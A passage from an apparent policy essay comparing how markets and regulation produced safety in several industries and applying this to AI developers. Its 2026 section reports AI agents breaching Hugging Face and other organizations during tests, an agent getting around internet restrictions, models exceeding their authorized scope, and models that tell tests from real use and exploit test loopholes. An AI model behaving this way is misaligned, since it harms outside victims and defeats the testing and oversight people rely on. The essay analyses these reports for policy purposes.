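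Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong tested what people in the industry believed by looking up the home purchases of middle managers who worked on mortgage securities. If these managers had expected a crash, they should have sold their houses or put off buying, but they were no more cautious than lawyers or than analysts who covered other industries. This is good evidence that many insiders did not expect a crash, though we can infer little from it about what chief executives knew.

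### Could investors not see the risk, or did they not need to look?

One explanation of the 2008 crisis is that markets are bad at pricing risks that threaten the whole system. A lender can compare one bank with another, but the danger came from many banks holding similar assets and relying on similar short-term loans. A single lender couldn't see all those connections and had no reason to pay for the damage one bank's failure does to others.

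Charles Calomiris, an economist at Columbia University, and others blame the government for disabling market discipline. They argue that deposit insurance and past rescues made creditors careless about risk, an effect economists call moral hazard. Rules based on credit ratings also gave fund managers a reason to want generous ratings, which let them buy securities with higher returns while appearing to follow the rules.

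There is good evidence that guarantees weaken discipline. Between 1907 and 1917, eight American states set up deposit insurance for the banks they chartered, while federally chartered banks remained uninsured. Calomiris and Matthew Jaremski found that the insured banks attracted deposits from uninsured competitors and took more risk. All eight insurance systems later collapsed. In more recent data, Viral Acharya and colleagues found that among small and medium-sized institutions, riskier ones paid more to borrow. They found no such relationship among the largest institutions, which creditors expected the government to save.

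Some of the clearest evidence that investors and depositors can influence how much risk banks take comes from the period before federal deposit insurance began in 1934. Banks then typically held much more capital than they did in 2007. When New York banks suffered heavy losses in the early 1930s, they cut dividends and replaced loans with cash and government bonds. Charles Calomiris and Berry Wilson argue that the banks did this because depositors would otherwise have withdrawn their money.

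But about 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, so depositors' vigilance didn't make the system safe. It may have made the Depression worse, since a bank that protects its depositors by holding more cash lends less to businesses. Defenders of the older system reply that many states prevented banks from opening branches, which left thousands of small banks dependent on one town or crop. Canada allowed branches and had no deposit insurance until 1967, and none of its banks failed in the 1930s.

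The older system also had rules that encouraged caution. If a federally chartered American bank failed, its shareholders could lose their investment and also have to pay its creditors up to the face value of their shares. This gave them more reason to avoid risk than shareholders have today.

Calomiris has more trouble explaining the behavior of investors without a guarantee. Nobody had promised to protect bank shareholders, yet they paid high prices for bank shares until 2007. Matthew Baron and Wei Xiong studied 20 countries between 1920 and 2012 and found that rapid growth in bank lending made a crash in bank shares more likely. Shareholders should have demanded higher returns for that risk, but average returns after such booms were unusually low. Investors around the world also bought triple-A mortgage securities that no government had guaranteed.

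Guarantees probably explain the low interest rates that the largest banks paid on their debt better than misjudgment does. Misjudgment better explains the prices of bank shares and mortgage securities, though rules that rewarded buyers for trusting ratings may have contributed. If that is right, ending bailouts would make creditors more careful but wouldn't stop many of them from misjudging risk at the same time.

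### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a lender to technology companies, had $209 billion of assets at the end of 2022. Insurance covered about 6% of its deposits by value, so its customers had far more reason to monitor it than most depositors do. The bank had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Its published accounts showed an unrecognized loss of $15.2 billion on bonds it planned to hold until they matured, nearly as much as its total equity of $16.3 billion.

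Shareholders did react, and by early March 2023 the bank's shares had lost roughly two-thirds of their late-2021 value, although a slump in technology companies explains part of the fall. Most depositors stayed, and Moody's still rated the bank's parent company A3, which is comfortably investment grade.

On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked to withdraw another $100 billion on the morning of March 10. Together, these withdrawals and requests came to about 85% of the bank's deposits. Regulators closed the bank that day.

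Depositors imposed market discipline only when it was too late for managers to change course. If they had started asking for higher interest in early 2022, the bank would have had a year to sell bonds or raise capital. Each depositor acted reasonably, since a company that keeps its payroll in a bank has little to gain from studying the bank's accounts but a lot to lose by being the last to withdraw its money.

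The case also tests the moral-hazard explanation, because customers who were sure of a rescue would have had no reason to run. On March 12 the government did protect all of the bank's deposits, including the uninsured ones, so large depositors at other banks now have more reason to expect a rescue than these customers had.

Supervisors had noticed many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems but did little about them. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. When the bank's model showed too much risk from rising interest rates, managers changed the model's assumptions instead of the investments. The review blamed slow supervision and 2019 rules that had relaxed requirements for banks of this size.

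### Looser rules in 2025 and 2026

After 2008, governments made banks hold more capital and tested whether they could survive a severe recession. Congress also told American regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules. Regulators have recently begun to loosen some of the other requirements.

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve announced plans to cut the staff of its supervision division in Washington by about 30% by the end of 2026. The following month it told examiners to focus on serious financial risks rather than procedures and paperwork. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank does not obviously support having fewer examiners, but it gives some support to the change of emphasis, because the bank's examiners had produced a long list of findings without forcing it to fix the most dangerous one.

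American regulators also relaxed a leverage rule for the largest banks from April 2026. The rule requires capital in proportion to everything a bank owns, however safe, so it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of risk. Regulators said it had discouraged banks from trading government bonds, a low-risk business that markets need. They estimated that the change would reduce required capital by less than 2% for the parent companies but by more than a quarter for their banking subsidiaries. Critics object that the subsidiaries hold the insured deposits.

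Regulators have also abandoned a 2023 plan that would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16%, in favor of a milder version. In Britain, the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for banks' capital in December 2025 from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets, the first cut since it set the benchmark in 2015.

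## What the industries have in common and where they differ

The table compares the six industries on the six conditions for market-driven safety. The last column gives the most likely main source of each industry's safety, whether or not that safety was worth its cost.

| Industry | Buyers see the risk | Buyers bear the harm | Harm is quick and traceable | Failures are frequent and small | Sellers have much to lose | A safer alternative is on sale | What supplied most of the safety |
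|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Barely, before published tests | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Roads, driving laws and vehicle standards, with ratings added later |
| Airlines and aircraft | Passengers can't rank airlines | Yes | Yes | No longer | Yes | Usually | Public rules and shared investigations |
| Medicines | No | Yes | Rarely | Frequent but hard to notice | Yes | Often | Tests required by law |
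| Cigarettes | Many didn't until the 1960s | Mostly | No | No | Yes, but decades later | Not until recently | Public research, taxes and restrictions |
| Nuclear power | No | No, neighbors do | Meltdowns yes, cancers no | No | Yes, up to a limit | Customers can rarely choose | Public rules, with inspections by other owners |
| Banks | Partly, and late | Only some of it | Hidden for years, then sudden | Single failures yes, crises no | Less if they borrow heavily | Yes | Capital, which depositors demanded before 1934 and regulators since |

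How much regulation improved car safety is open to dispute. Kahane attributes about half of the improvement to vehicles and half to everything else, but nobody has cleanly separated the equipment carmakers fitted only because the standards required it from the equipment they would have fitted anyway.

Bank investors seem to have responded to risk only partly, and late. Several studies found that they charge risky banks more, but economists at the New York Fed, writing on the blog Liberty Street Economics, found that stock investors paid attention to banks' risks only after the run of March 2023, and then at fewer than a third of listed banks. Investors seem to have reacted mostly to which banks were in the news.

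Airlines get a "no longer" for frequent failures because crashes are now rare, although reports of near misses partly make up for this.

### One missing condition can be enough

Customers didn't supply most of the safety in any of these industries, including cars and airlines, which meet most of the conditions. Banking before 1934 may be an exception, but thousands of banks still failed in that period.

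In the earlier model, buyers reward safety in proportion to k·s, so a buyer who bears all the harm (s = 1) but notices none of the risk (k = 0) gives the seller no reason to spend money on safety. Car buyers before 1978 were close to that position. Crash-test ratings gave them the main thing they lacked, a way to notice the risk, and revealed a demand for safety that the industry had doubted since Ford's campaign.

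Published tar figures helped smokers much less than crash-test ratings helped car buyers, because no cigarette was close to safe. The tar figures were also harder to correct. Researchers can compare a car's crash-test rating with road deaths within a few years, but they took decades to establish that low-tar brands were no safer than medium-tar ones.

The six industries provide no clear case of competition correcting a harm that appeared decades after purchase or fell on people other than the buyer. The tar derby comes closest, since the move away from strong unfiltered cigarettes probably prevented some cancers. But six industries are too few to separate the effects of six conditions. Cigarettes and nuclear power each fail to meet several of the conditions, so we can't tell which unmet condition did the most damage.

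Most of the systems that worked combined public rules with some private pressure. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1984) explains why combining rules with one such pressure, lawsuits, can work better than either alone. A regulator doesn't know how dangerous each company is, and a company that causes harm may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay the damages.

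Suppose the right precautions cost $40,000 at one factory and $160,000 at another, and the regulator can't tell which is which. A single standard of $100,000 is wrong by $60,000 at both. If the threat of lawsuits makes each factory spend three quarters of the right amount, they spend $30,000 and $120,000. Adding a minimum of $40,000 raises the first factory's spending to the right amount and leaves the second's at $120,000. Pressure from customers could have the same effect as lawsuits, as it does when carmakers exceed federal standards to win an award.

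The strictness of the rules also varies with what buyers can learn about a product's safety. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares nuclear power, aviation, medicines and food, and finds that governments commonly set the acceptable level of risk and companies must then show that their products meet it. American carmakers, whose customers can look up a safety rating, certify their own new models as meeting federal standards, and the government checks some of the cars later.

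### Laws that followed disasters

Many of the major laws in these industries came soon after people died or lost their savings. The drug law of 1938 followed deaths from poisoned medicine, the drug law of 1962 followed thalidomide, and the aircraft law of 2020 followed the two 737 MAX crashes. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) lists older examples, including mining and railroad accidents, cholera epidemics and London's "killer fogs".

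Scholars have repeated this observation more often than they have tested it, as Carpenter and Sin complain in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007). *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (Romano, 2024) is one of the few tests. Romano classified 10 of 25 important American banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010 as crisis-driven, meaning that Congress passed them during a financial crisis or within two years of the end of one.

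One of her tests shows that the dates of these ten laws are clustered rather than random. This proves little, because she counts a law as crisis-driven only if it passed during or just after one of three crises. Her other test avoids this problem by pooling all 25 laws, and it also shows that Congress was more likely to act in crisis years, which made up 21 of the 84 years studied. Congress therefore passed about one important banking law every two years during and just after crises, and one every four years at other times.

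The difference is real, but 15 of the 25 laws were not responses to a crisis. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) goes further and argues that seven major financial laws passed between 1913 and 2020 show no common pattern of responding to crises.

The other industries have exceptions too. Congress required licenses for nuclear power before any commercial reactor had operated, and with cigarettes there was never one distinct disaster for legislators to respond to. The car safety law of 1966 followed a rising death rate and the publicity around Ralph Nader's criticism of carmakers. *Policy Shock* compares regulation after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. Its concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), adds another exception, the Acid Rain Program of 1990, which followed no crisis. It also suggests that mass shootings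 in the United States and Hurricane Katrina produced no significant change in regulation. The book can't show how often disasters lead to new rules, because it deliberately covers cases in which some change followed.

Still, learning from disasters was the usual method in medicines and aviation, and it worked because each disaster was small compared with the society that suffered it. The poisoned elixir killed 105 people, and every later patient benefited from the law that followed. The method is less reliable against a disaster worse than any so far. Bennear (2017), in *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret*, finds that earlier policy often turns out to have neglected extreme events. For example, the levees around New Orleans were designed for "standard" hurricanes rather than the most severe ones.

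### Were those laws well designed?

Romano has long argued that laws passed in a crisis tend to be bad. Legislators have to act before anyone knows what went wrong, so they pass what *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* calls "off-the-rack solutions" that may not fit the problem. The laws are hard to repeal, partly because the companies they burden come to depend on them. Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, said in 2015 that burdensome regulation in some cases acted as "a bit of a moat" around his bank's business.

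Romano's data show that crisis-driven banking laws contain more regulation than other banking laws and that more regulation follows them. They don't show that the regulation is bad, and she says her theory doesn't imply that it is. Part of the difference may come from who was in office, since her later work, *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, finds that crisis-driven laws tend to come from more liberal Congresses.

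Balleisen says one factor that makes a reform significant rather than cosmetic is whether the government had already invested in a reform that opponents had blocked. Romano criticizes something similar. A bill that has waited for years may not fit the latest disaster, but its supporters and opponents have had time to find its faults.

The two drug laws illustrate both possibilities. Reformers had been pressing for most of the 1938 law since the early 1930s, but it was only after the elixir deaths that Congress added a requirement to show that new drugs were safe. That requirement was hasty, but it fitted the problem well. The 1962 law used a ready-made proposal. Its requirement to prove that a drug works had little to do with thalidomide, but it still exposed hundreds of ineffective products.

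Legislators don't accept every proposal that follows a disaster. Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, studied votes in the House of Representatives after five disasters, including Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. On 15 related bills and amendments, the average member was less likely to take the environmentalist side than on other votes in the same year. According to UCLA's summary, *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), the sponsors had used the disasters to propose tougher measures, which put off moderates. After Three Mile Island, the House rejected a six-month halt to construction permits for reactors by 254 votes to 135.

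Kahn took his list of important votes from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, and it leaves out some easy ones. For example, the study doesn't include the House's 350 to 10 vote the same year to spend another $5 million on training nuclear inspectors. His results are therefore good evidence that Congress resists the most ambitious proposals after a disaster, but weaker evidence about how it treats modest ones.

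To deal with bad crisis laws, Romano proposes sunset clauses, which would force legislators to review a law after the panic or let it expire (described in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation*, 2013). But opponents of a good law could then end it by doing nothing. *Policy Shock* (2017) recommends permanent, expert agencies to investigate crises and propose reforms. The NTSB already does this for American aviation, and its record is a reasonable argument for trying the same elsewhere. Neither proposal has to slow the first response much, because the whole process often takes a decade or more anyway, according to Balleisen.

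### Banks, low-tar cigarettes and reactors

Of the six industries, banking is the hardest to reconcile with the conclusion that rules supply safety. In 2007, as the financial crisis began, American banks were among the most heavily regulated companies in the country and had investors with money at risk. This combination of rules and market pressure had worked in other industries.

Two checks protect people much better than one only if they draw on different information. Regulators and investors both relied on credit ratings that the issuers of the securities had paid for, so when the ratings proved wrong, both safeguards failed together. Similarly, the government published figures for low-tar cigarettes from a smoking machine, and smokers chose their brands by them. With the 737 MAX, the FAA and the airlines both depended on what Boeing told them about its software. Car safety comes closer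 to having separate checks, because the government and the insurers run different crash tests, and the insurers' test found weaknesses that the government's had missed.

Low-tar cigarettes also show that companies can compete vigorously on a safety rating without making their customers safer. Carmakers compete on crash-test scores too, but passengers can't offset a good score the way smokers offset low tar ratings by changing how they smoked.

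If strict rules on nuclear power lead a utility to burn coal instead, deaths from the smoke don't appear in the nuclear industry's accident record. The last column of the table is therefore not enough to judge whether an industry has the right amount of regulation.

### Two industries outside the six

Offshore oil drilling had a specialized regulator, but it did not prevent the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig, which killed 11 workers and spilled about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The agency responsible for safety, the Minerals Management Service, also collected the government's oil revenue from the companies it regulated. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports that, a month after the spill, the Interior Department decided to break up the agency.

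Critics disagree about whether that was the real fault. *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2017) argues that oil companies had long taken advantage of a weak regulator. In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), the political scientist Christopher Carrigan doubts that an agency with conflicting duties is bound to fail. He also finds, in *Reform in Real Time*, that splitting the agency did little to change how its staff worked together. If he is right, the split was one of the cosmetic reforms that Balleisen describes.

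Much of the harm from drilling fell on people who weren't the oil companies' customers, which fits the pattern of markets failing to deliver safety in such cases. Drilling also suggests that creating a regulatory agency isn't enough to correct that failure.

Ski bindings are the opposite case. No U.S. federal standard governs these devices, which hold a boot to a ski and release it in a fall. Robert Johnson, an orthopedic surgeon, and two colleagues began recording injuries at a Vermont ski area in 1972. Over about two decades, lower-leg injuries fell by more than 80%, largely because bindings improved and shops learned to adjust them properly. Skiers bore the harm themselves, felt it at once and could see other skiers' injuries, so nearly all the conditions for markets to deliver safety held. Lawsuits may also have helped, since a shop that followed the industry's voluntary standards was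 easier to defend in court.

Even here, the improvement was greatest for the injury that the bindings were designed to prevent. Serious knee injuries roughly tripled over the same period, because a binding that releases in time to protect the shin may not release soon enough to protect the knee.

Ski bindings therefore support the pattern, but they also suggest that the six industries make markets look worse at delivering safety than they are. All six were large or frightening enough to attract legislators' attention, and nobody knows how many smaller products became safer without it.

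## How far the lessons support optimism about AI companies' incentives

Ski bindings became safer without a federal standard, and optimists have good reasons to think AI will follow the same course. Much of what people call AI safety is something customers already pay for. A company that lets an AI system pay its invoices loses money when the system pays the wrong ones, and a law firm can't use a system that shows one client's files to another. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), an essay on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, treats safety as one more capability that developers have to improve as people use AI for more important work. The essay finds some truth in the view that safety will therefore "take care of itself", but it rejects that view overall.

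Business buyers can also test an AI system on their own work, whereas car buyers in 1955 could not test a car's crash protection. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that organizations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole, they argue, its owner would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. They expect market forces to be the main reason companies keep people in control of AI, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using.

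Finally, a developer could lose its customers after an accident. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, makes the general point in a manifesto on the website of his firm, a16z, that "the seller either learns and changes when the buyer fails to show" or leaves the market. According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he also fears that big AI companies will use false claims of danger to win government protection from competitors.

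LeCun's argument is about engineers rather than customers. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he compares the fear of AI to a fear in 1960 that someone would build the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people in it without a test flight. He says that nobody would do that, and that airliners became safe through decades of careful work. Geo News' *What makes Meta scientist Yann LeCun so sure AI is absolutely safe?* quotes him predicting the same for AI. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died during those decades. LeCun may be right that engineers can make AI safe, but his comparison doesn't explain why a company would pay them to do it before releasing a product.

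Few of these writers claim that markets alone are enough. Andreessen's passage is about sellers in general. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, quotes Narayanan as saying that safety is "amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions". Narayanan and Kapoor write that companies have very often competed by cutting safety, for example in steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation, and that this stopped once regulation made them bear the costs. Zuckerberg and Huang, whose remarks opened the argument, rely much more on the market.

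### The six conditions applied to AI

How far the lessons support optimism depends on the kind of harm. Everyday failures, such as errors, leaks and bad advice, meet most of the six conditions for market-driven safety, and they mostly hurt the person or company using the system. Other harms fall on outsiders, such as the victims of AI-assisted fraud or hacking. Catastrophes, such as an engineered epidemic or an AI system that nobody can bring back under control, meet almost none of the conditions.

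| Condition | Everyday failures | Harm to outsiders | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers see the risk | Often | Rarely | No |
| Buyers bear the harm | Mostly | No | Yes, but one buyer's choice hardly changes the risk |
| Harm is quick and traceable | Often | Sometimes | Perhaps, but too late |
| Failures are frequent and small | Yes | Some are | No, though smaller failures may give warning |
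| Sellers have much to lose | Yes | Only if someone makes them pay | Yes, but far less than the damage |
| A safer alternative is on sale | Usually | Buyers have little reason to choose it | Choosing it doesn't protect the buyer |

Testing often misses rare failures. A company that tries a system on 1,000 tasks will almost certainly notice an error that occurs once in 100 tasks, but has a 1% chance of seeing one that occurs once in 100,000. If it then runs 10,000 tasks a day, it will encounter the rarer error about every ten days. A chatbot's advice is also hard to judge, because people often ask about medicine or law when they don't know the answer.

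Even developers may not know how dangerous a system is. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts contributed to, says that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Developers could therefore miss a dangerous capability before release. Massengill was in a similar position in 1937, when it sold a poisonous medicine that it hadn't thought to test for toxicity.

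The argument that customers want obedient systems becomes a reason for concern when the customer is a criminal. Someone who wants phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords, benefits from a system that writes them on request. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a thief. Still, developers spend money to reduce some dangers that their customers hardly notice. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

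Whether people can trace the harm depends on the product. An engineer may find within an hour that AI-written code crashed a website, but if a chatbot makes a lonely person more isolated over several years, nobody may ever be able to prove that the chatbot was the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor cite social media as a market that failed in this way. Researchers still disagree about what harm its recommendation algorithms do, so companies lose little by neglecting safety, and competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely on the algorithms more. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble social media and others to resemble transport.

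Developers get plenty of practice with everyday failures. At least 700 million people use the leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a fault that affects one in a million users each week affects at least 700 people. According to Windows on Theory, there is probably not enough time to learn about larger dangers this way. Aviation took 50 years to reduce deaths per passenger-kilometer about a hundredfold, or roughly 9% a year. At that pace, five years would bring a reduction of 37%. Software fixes can reach every user much faster than new parts can reach every aircraft, so AI safety could improve faster, but only against faults developers have already found.

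Optimists and pessimists disagree most about whether a catastrophe would come with warnings. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deceptive AI systems as an engineering problem that developers can solve with testing, partly by using AI to detect the deception. If they are right, developers will learn from small failures how to prevent large ones, but those small failures may never appear if some systems behave well only during testing.

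The leading developers have a lot to lose. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. But even that may not be enough to keep a developer from risking other people's safety. Suppose testing a model for two more months would cost a developer worth $1 trillion $5 billion in profit and reduce the chance of a $50 trillion disaster by 1 in 1,000. The tests are worth $50 billion to society but at most $1 billion to the company, less than they cost it, so it skips them. A company that expects to fall behind its rivals has even less future business to protect.

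Customers can usually switch to a more reliable AI system, but people who want fewer safeguards can switch too. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that widely available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones. They conclude that governments should focus on making society harder to attack, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals find weaknesses in their software. They note that this approach imposes no costs on AI companies. It may well be the best protection against criminals, but it gives developers no new reason to prevent harm themselves.

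### Who pays for safety in the supply chain

Many people use AI through products that companies build on a developer's model. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) asks how much the developer and these companies would each spend on safety. Tsoy assumes that one developer sells access to several competing firms, which might be travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs, but it sometimes makes harmful mistakes, such as giving bad legal advice about a canceled booking. The agency then loses money through fines or damage to its reputation.

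The developer first decides how much safety training to give its model, and then bargains with each firm over the price of access. Each firm adds safety training of its own and decides how much to sell. A firm's cost per sale is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and b measures how much accidents add. The firm's own safety training is k, and the developer's is n, counted from a baseline of 1. The exponent ρ, which is between 0 and 1, allows for the developer's training being less relevant to the firm's work, and β determines how quickly training reduces accidents.

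Each firm adds training until another dollar of it saves only a dollar. Unless the developer has already supplied more, the total amount of effective training, k + n^ρ, comes to

(βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here λ is the price of a unit of training, and A measures how much profit the firm loses when its own costs rise. Competition makes A larger than it would be if the industry acted as one company, because a firm with lower costs takes customers from its rivals and ignores their losses. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to five firms, with β equal to 1 and the first figure in the second column set at 100.

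| Similarity of the firms' products | Safety training that competing firms choose | Amount that would maximize their joint profit | Amount that would be best for firms and consumers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 100 | 100 | 122 |
| 0.4 | 79 | 56 | 84 |
| 0.8 | 74 | 38 | 68 |

When their products are very similar, competing firms choose nearly twice as much safety as they would if they could agree to spend less. This supports the optimists, and it is a reason to be suspicious if firms want to coordinate. But the amount they choose falls from 100 to 74 as competition becomes tougher, because each firm then has less profit to protect. The last column leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, so the best amount is probably higher than the column shows.

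The developer has a weaker incentive than the firms to do safety training, because its training helps all of them but it earns back only the part of their gain that it can win in bargaining. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the developer charges a subscription and receives half of each firm's gain. If the firms also do some training themselves, the developer supplies only a quarter as much as would be best for the industry. The firms would benefit from jointly paying it to do more, but each one bargains alone.

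In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never reduces total safety, although a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market. In an earlier model by Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, weak rules can reduce safety, but that model had only one firm using the AI and no competition.

Tsoy assumes that accidents cost firms money, which is what optimists need to establish. If customers and regulators don't notice accidents, firms lose nothing from them and don't spend on safety. The assumed cost also includes fines, so regulation drives some of the safety spending. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, and the model counts harm to outsiders only if a firm ends up paying for it. The model is therefore useful evidence about everyday failures, but it can't support optimism about catastrophes or about harm to outsiders that firms don't pay for.

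### Cruise and Waymo

Robotaxis are a favorable case for the market because they are AI products that can crash in public view. On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi ran her over, failed to detect her underneath, and dragged her 20 feet while pulling over. Bauranov recounts that Cruise's crash report left out the dragging.

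Federal investigators announced on October 17 that they were examining Cruise's fleet of nearly 600 vehicles, according to Freethought Blogs' *How safe are self-driving cars?* (2023). A week later the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless operations. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

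Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars to argue that safety is good for business. Waymo, the most cautious of the four companies they compare, became the most successful, while Cruise and Uber took more risks and gave up. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these results and that regulation played a "small but helpful role".

The order of events suggests regulation played a larger part in Cruise's failure. The injured woman wasn't a customer, and riders had little reason to leave Cruise in the three weeks before the suspension, because the company had kept the worst fact out of its report. The suspension stopped Cruise from running driverless cars in its home city. General Motors made the final decision for commercial reasons, saying the business would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market. Investors did punish Cruise, but after the permit authority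 had acted, much as most of Boeing's losses came after regulators grounded the 737 MAX. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say losing its license was a big part of why Cruise fell behind.

Four companies are also too few to establish a pattern, and Tesla doesn't fit it well. Narayanan and Kapoor call its approach aggressive, but it now runs robotaxis in Austin and other parts of Texas, according to Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*. Bauranov says states compete for these companies by making their rules as permissive as possible, so a company that dislikes one state's permit authority can start in another.

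Waymo had driven 200 million miles by February 2026, with two deaths. At the national rate of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 2.2. If Waymo were as dangerous as the average driver, it would have had a 62% chance of two deaths or fewer, so the deaths can't yet show whether it is safer. Serious injuries are more informative because they are more common. Ingram cites Waymo's own figures, which show 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries over almost 100 million miles. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* argues that the published data are enough to show that Waymos are safer, but some independent researchers remain unconvinced.

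Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes enough detail for such comparisons, according to Noema. Its openness hasn't forced the others to follow, and Tesla redacts the crash descriptions it gives to the federal government.

Waymo accounts for more than 95% of American robotaxi rides, so it has a strong reason to protect its reputation. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* predicts that companies will cut corners without sufficient regulation and clear standards, and Waymo's conduct is some evidence against this. But concern for reputation hasn't made companies learn from one another's accidents. Eight months after the Cruise crash, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier, tried to pull over, and pushed the barrier along five parked vehicles. Waymo cars also illegally passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in one school year. Bauranov wants regulators to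 be able to make every company test for a dangerous behavior once one company's cars have shown it, as aviation regulators do. Waymo's chief executive has expressed support for government regulation, as aircraft manufacturers did in the 1920s.

### Pauses and breaches in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. The victims of both companies' tests were outsiders rather than customers.

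Both developers then held back some of their work. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August. In September it announced a broader pause, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

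OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence for the optimists. Businesses don't want a system that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI gave up the release before any customer had complained. Fear of losing customers is a weaker explanation for the August pause, because customers don't seem to have punished OpenAI for the Hugging Face attack. Press reports put its annual recurring revenue above $40 billion in mid-August and, citing unnamed sources, near $70 billion in late September. But OpenAI released a popular new model in between, so revenue might have grown even faster without the attack.

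Regulators may have influenced OpenAI without ordering anything. According to Axios, the Federal Trade Commission had begun investigating AI developers before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Breaking into another company's computers can also lead to lawsuits or prosecution. A Senate inquiry opened in September, too late to have caused the August pause, though OpenAI could have anticipated it.

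It is harder to tell how much staff or conscience mattered. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September, warning that AI could kill everyone, but by then Anthropic had already paused some training. Executives at both companies have long said they fear disasters, and they may have meant it. They also had a selfish reason to pause, since an agent that escapes its test environment can damage its own developer. All these motives favored pausing, so we can't tell from the pauses alone which one was decisive.

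Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is more revealing, because safety conflicted with competition. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic evidently expected to lose business if it paused while its competitors didn't, and didn't expect customers to reward it enough to make up the loss. Its later pause suggests that it would still accept a short delay to part of its training.

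In September Amodei called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that developers needed to slow down together. Companies that expected the market to reward caution would need their rivals' agreement less. Andreessen's suspicion also applies here, since companies that agree to slow down may avoid some expensive competition. Zuckerberg pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns without any such agreement.

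## Private inspection, insurance and audits as a middle course

Some proposals for AI safety rely on private inspectors, rather than on customers or government officials alone, to check a developer's work. An insurer, a customer or a law would give the developer a reason to let the inspectors in. Americans tried several versions of this with steam boilers and electrical goods, and the results depended heavily on who paid the inspector.

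### Steamboats

A steamboat's boiler could explode if its iron weakened or its water ran low. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, compiled the record for America's western rivers. The table shows averages of their yearly rates.

| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1831 | 48 | 344 |
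| 1832–1838 | 21 | 228 |
| 1839–1845 | 10 | 78 |
| 1846–1852 | 8 | 98 |
| 1853–1860 | 2 | 28 |

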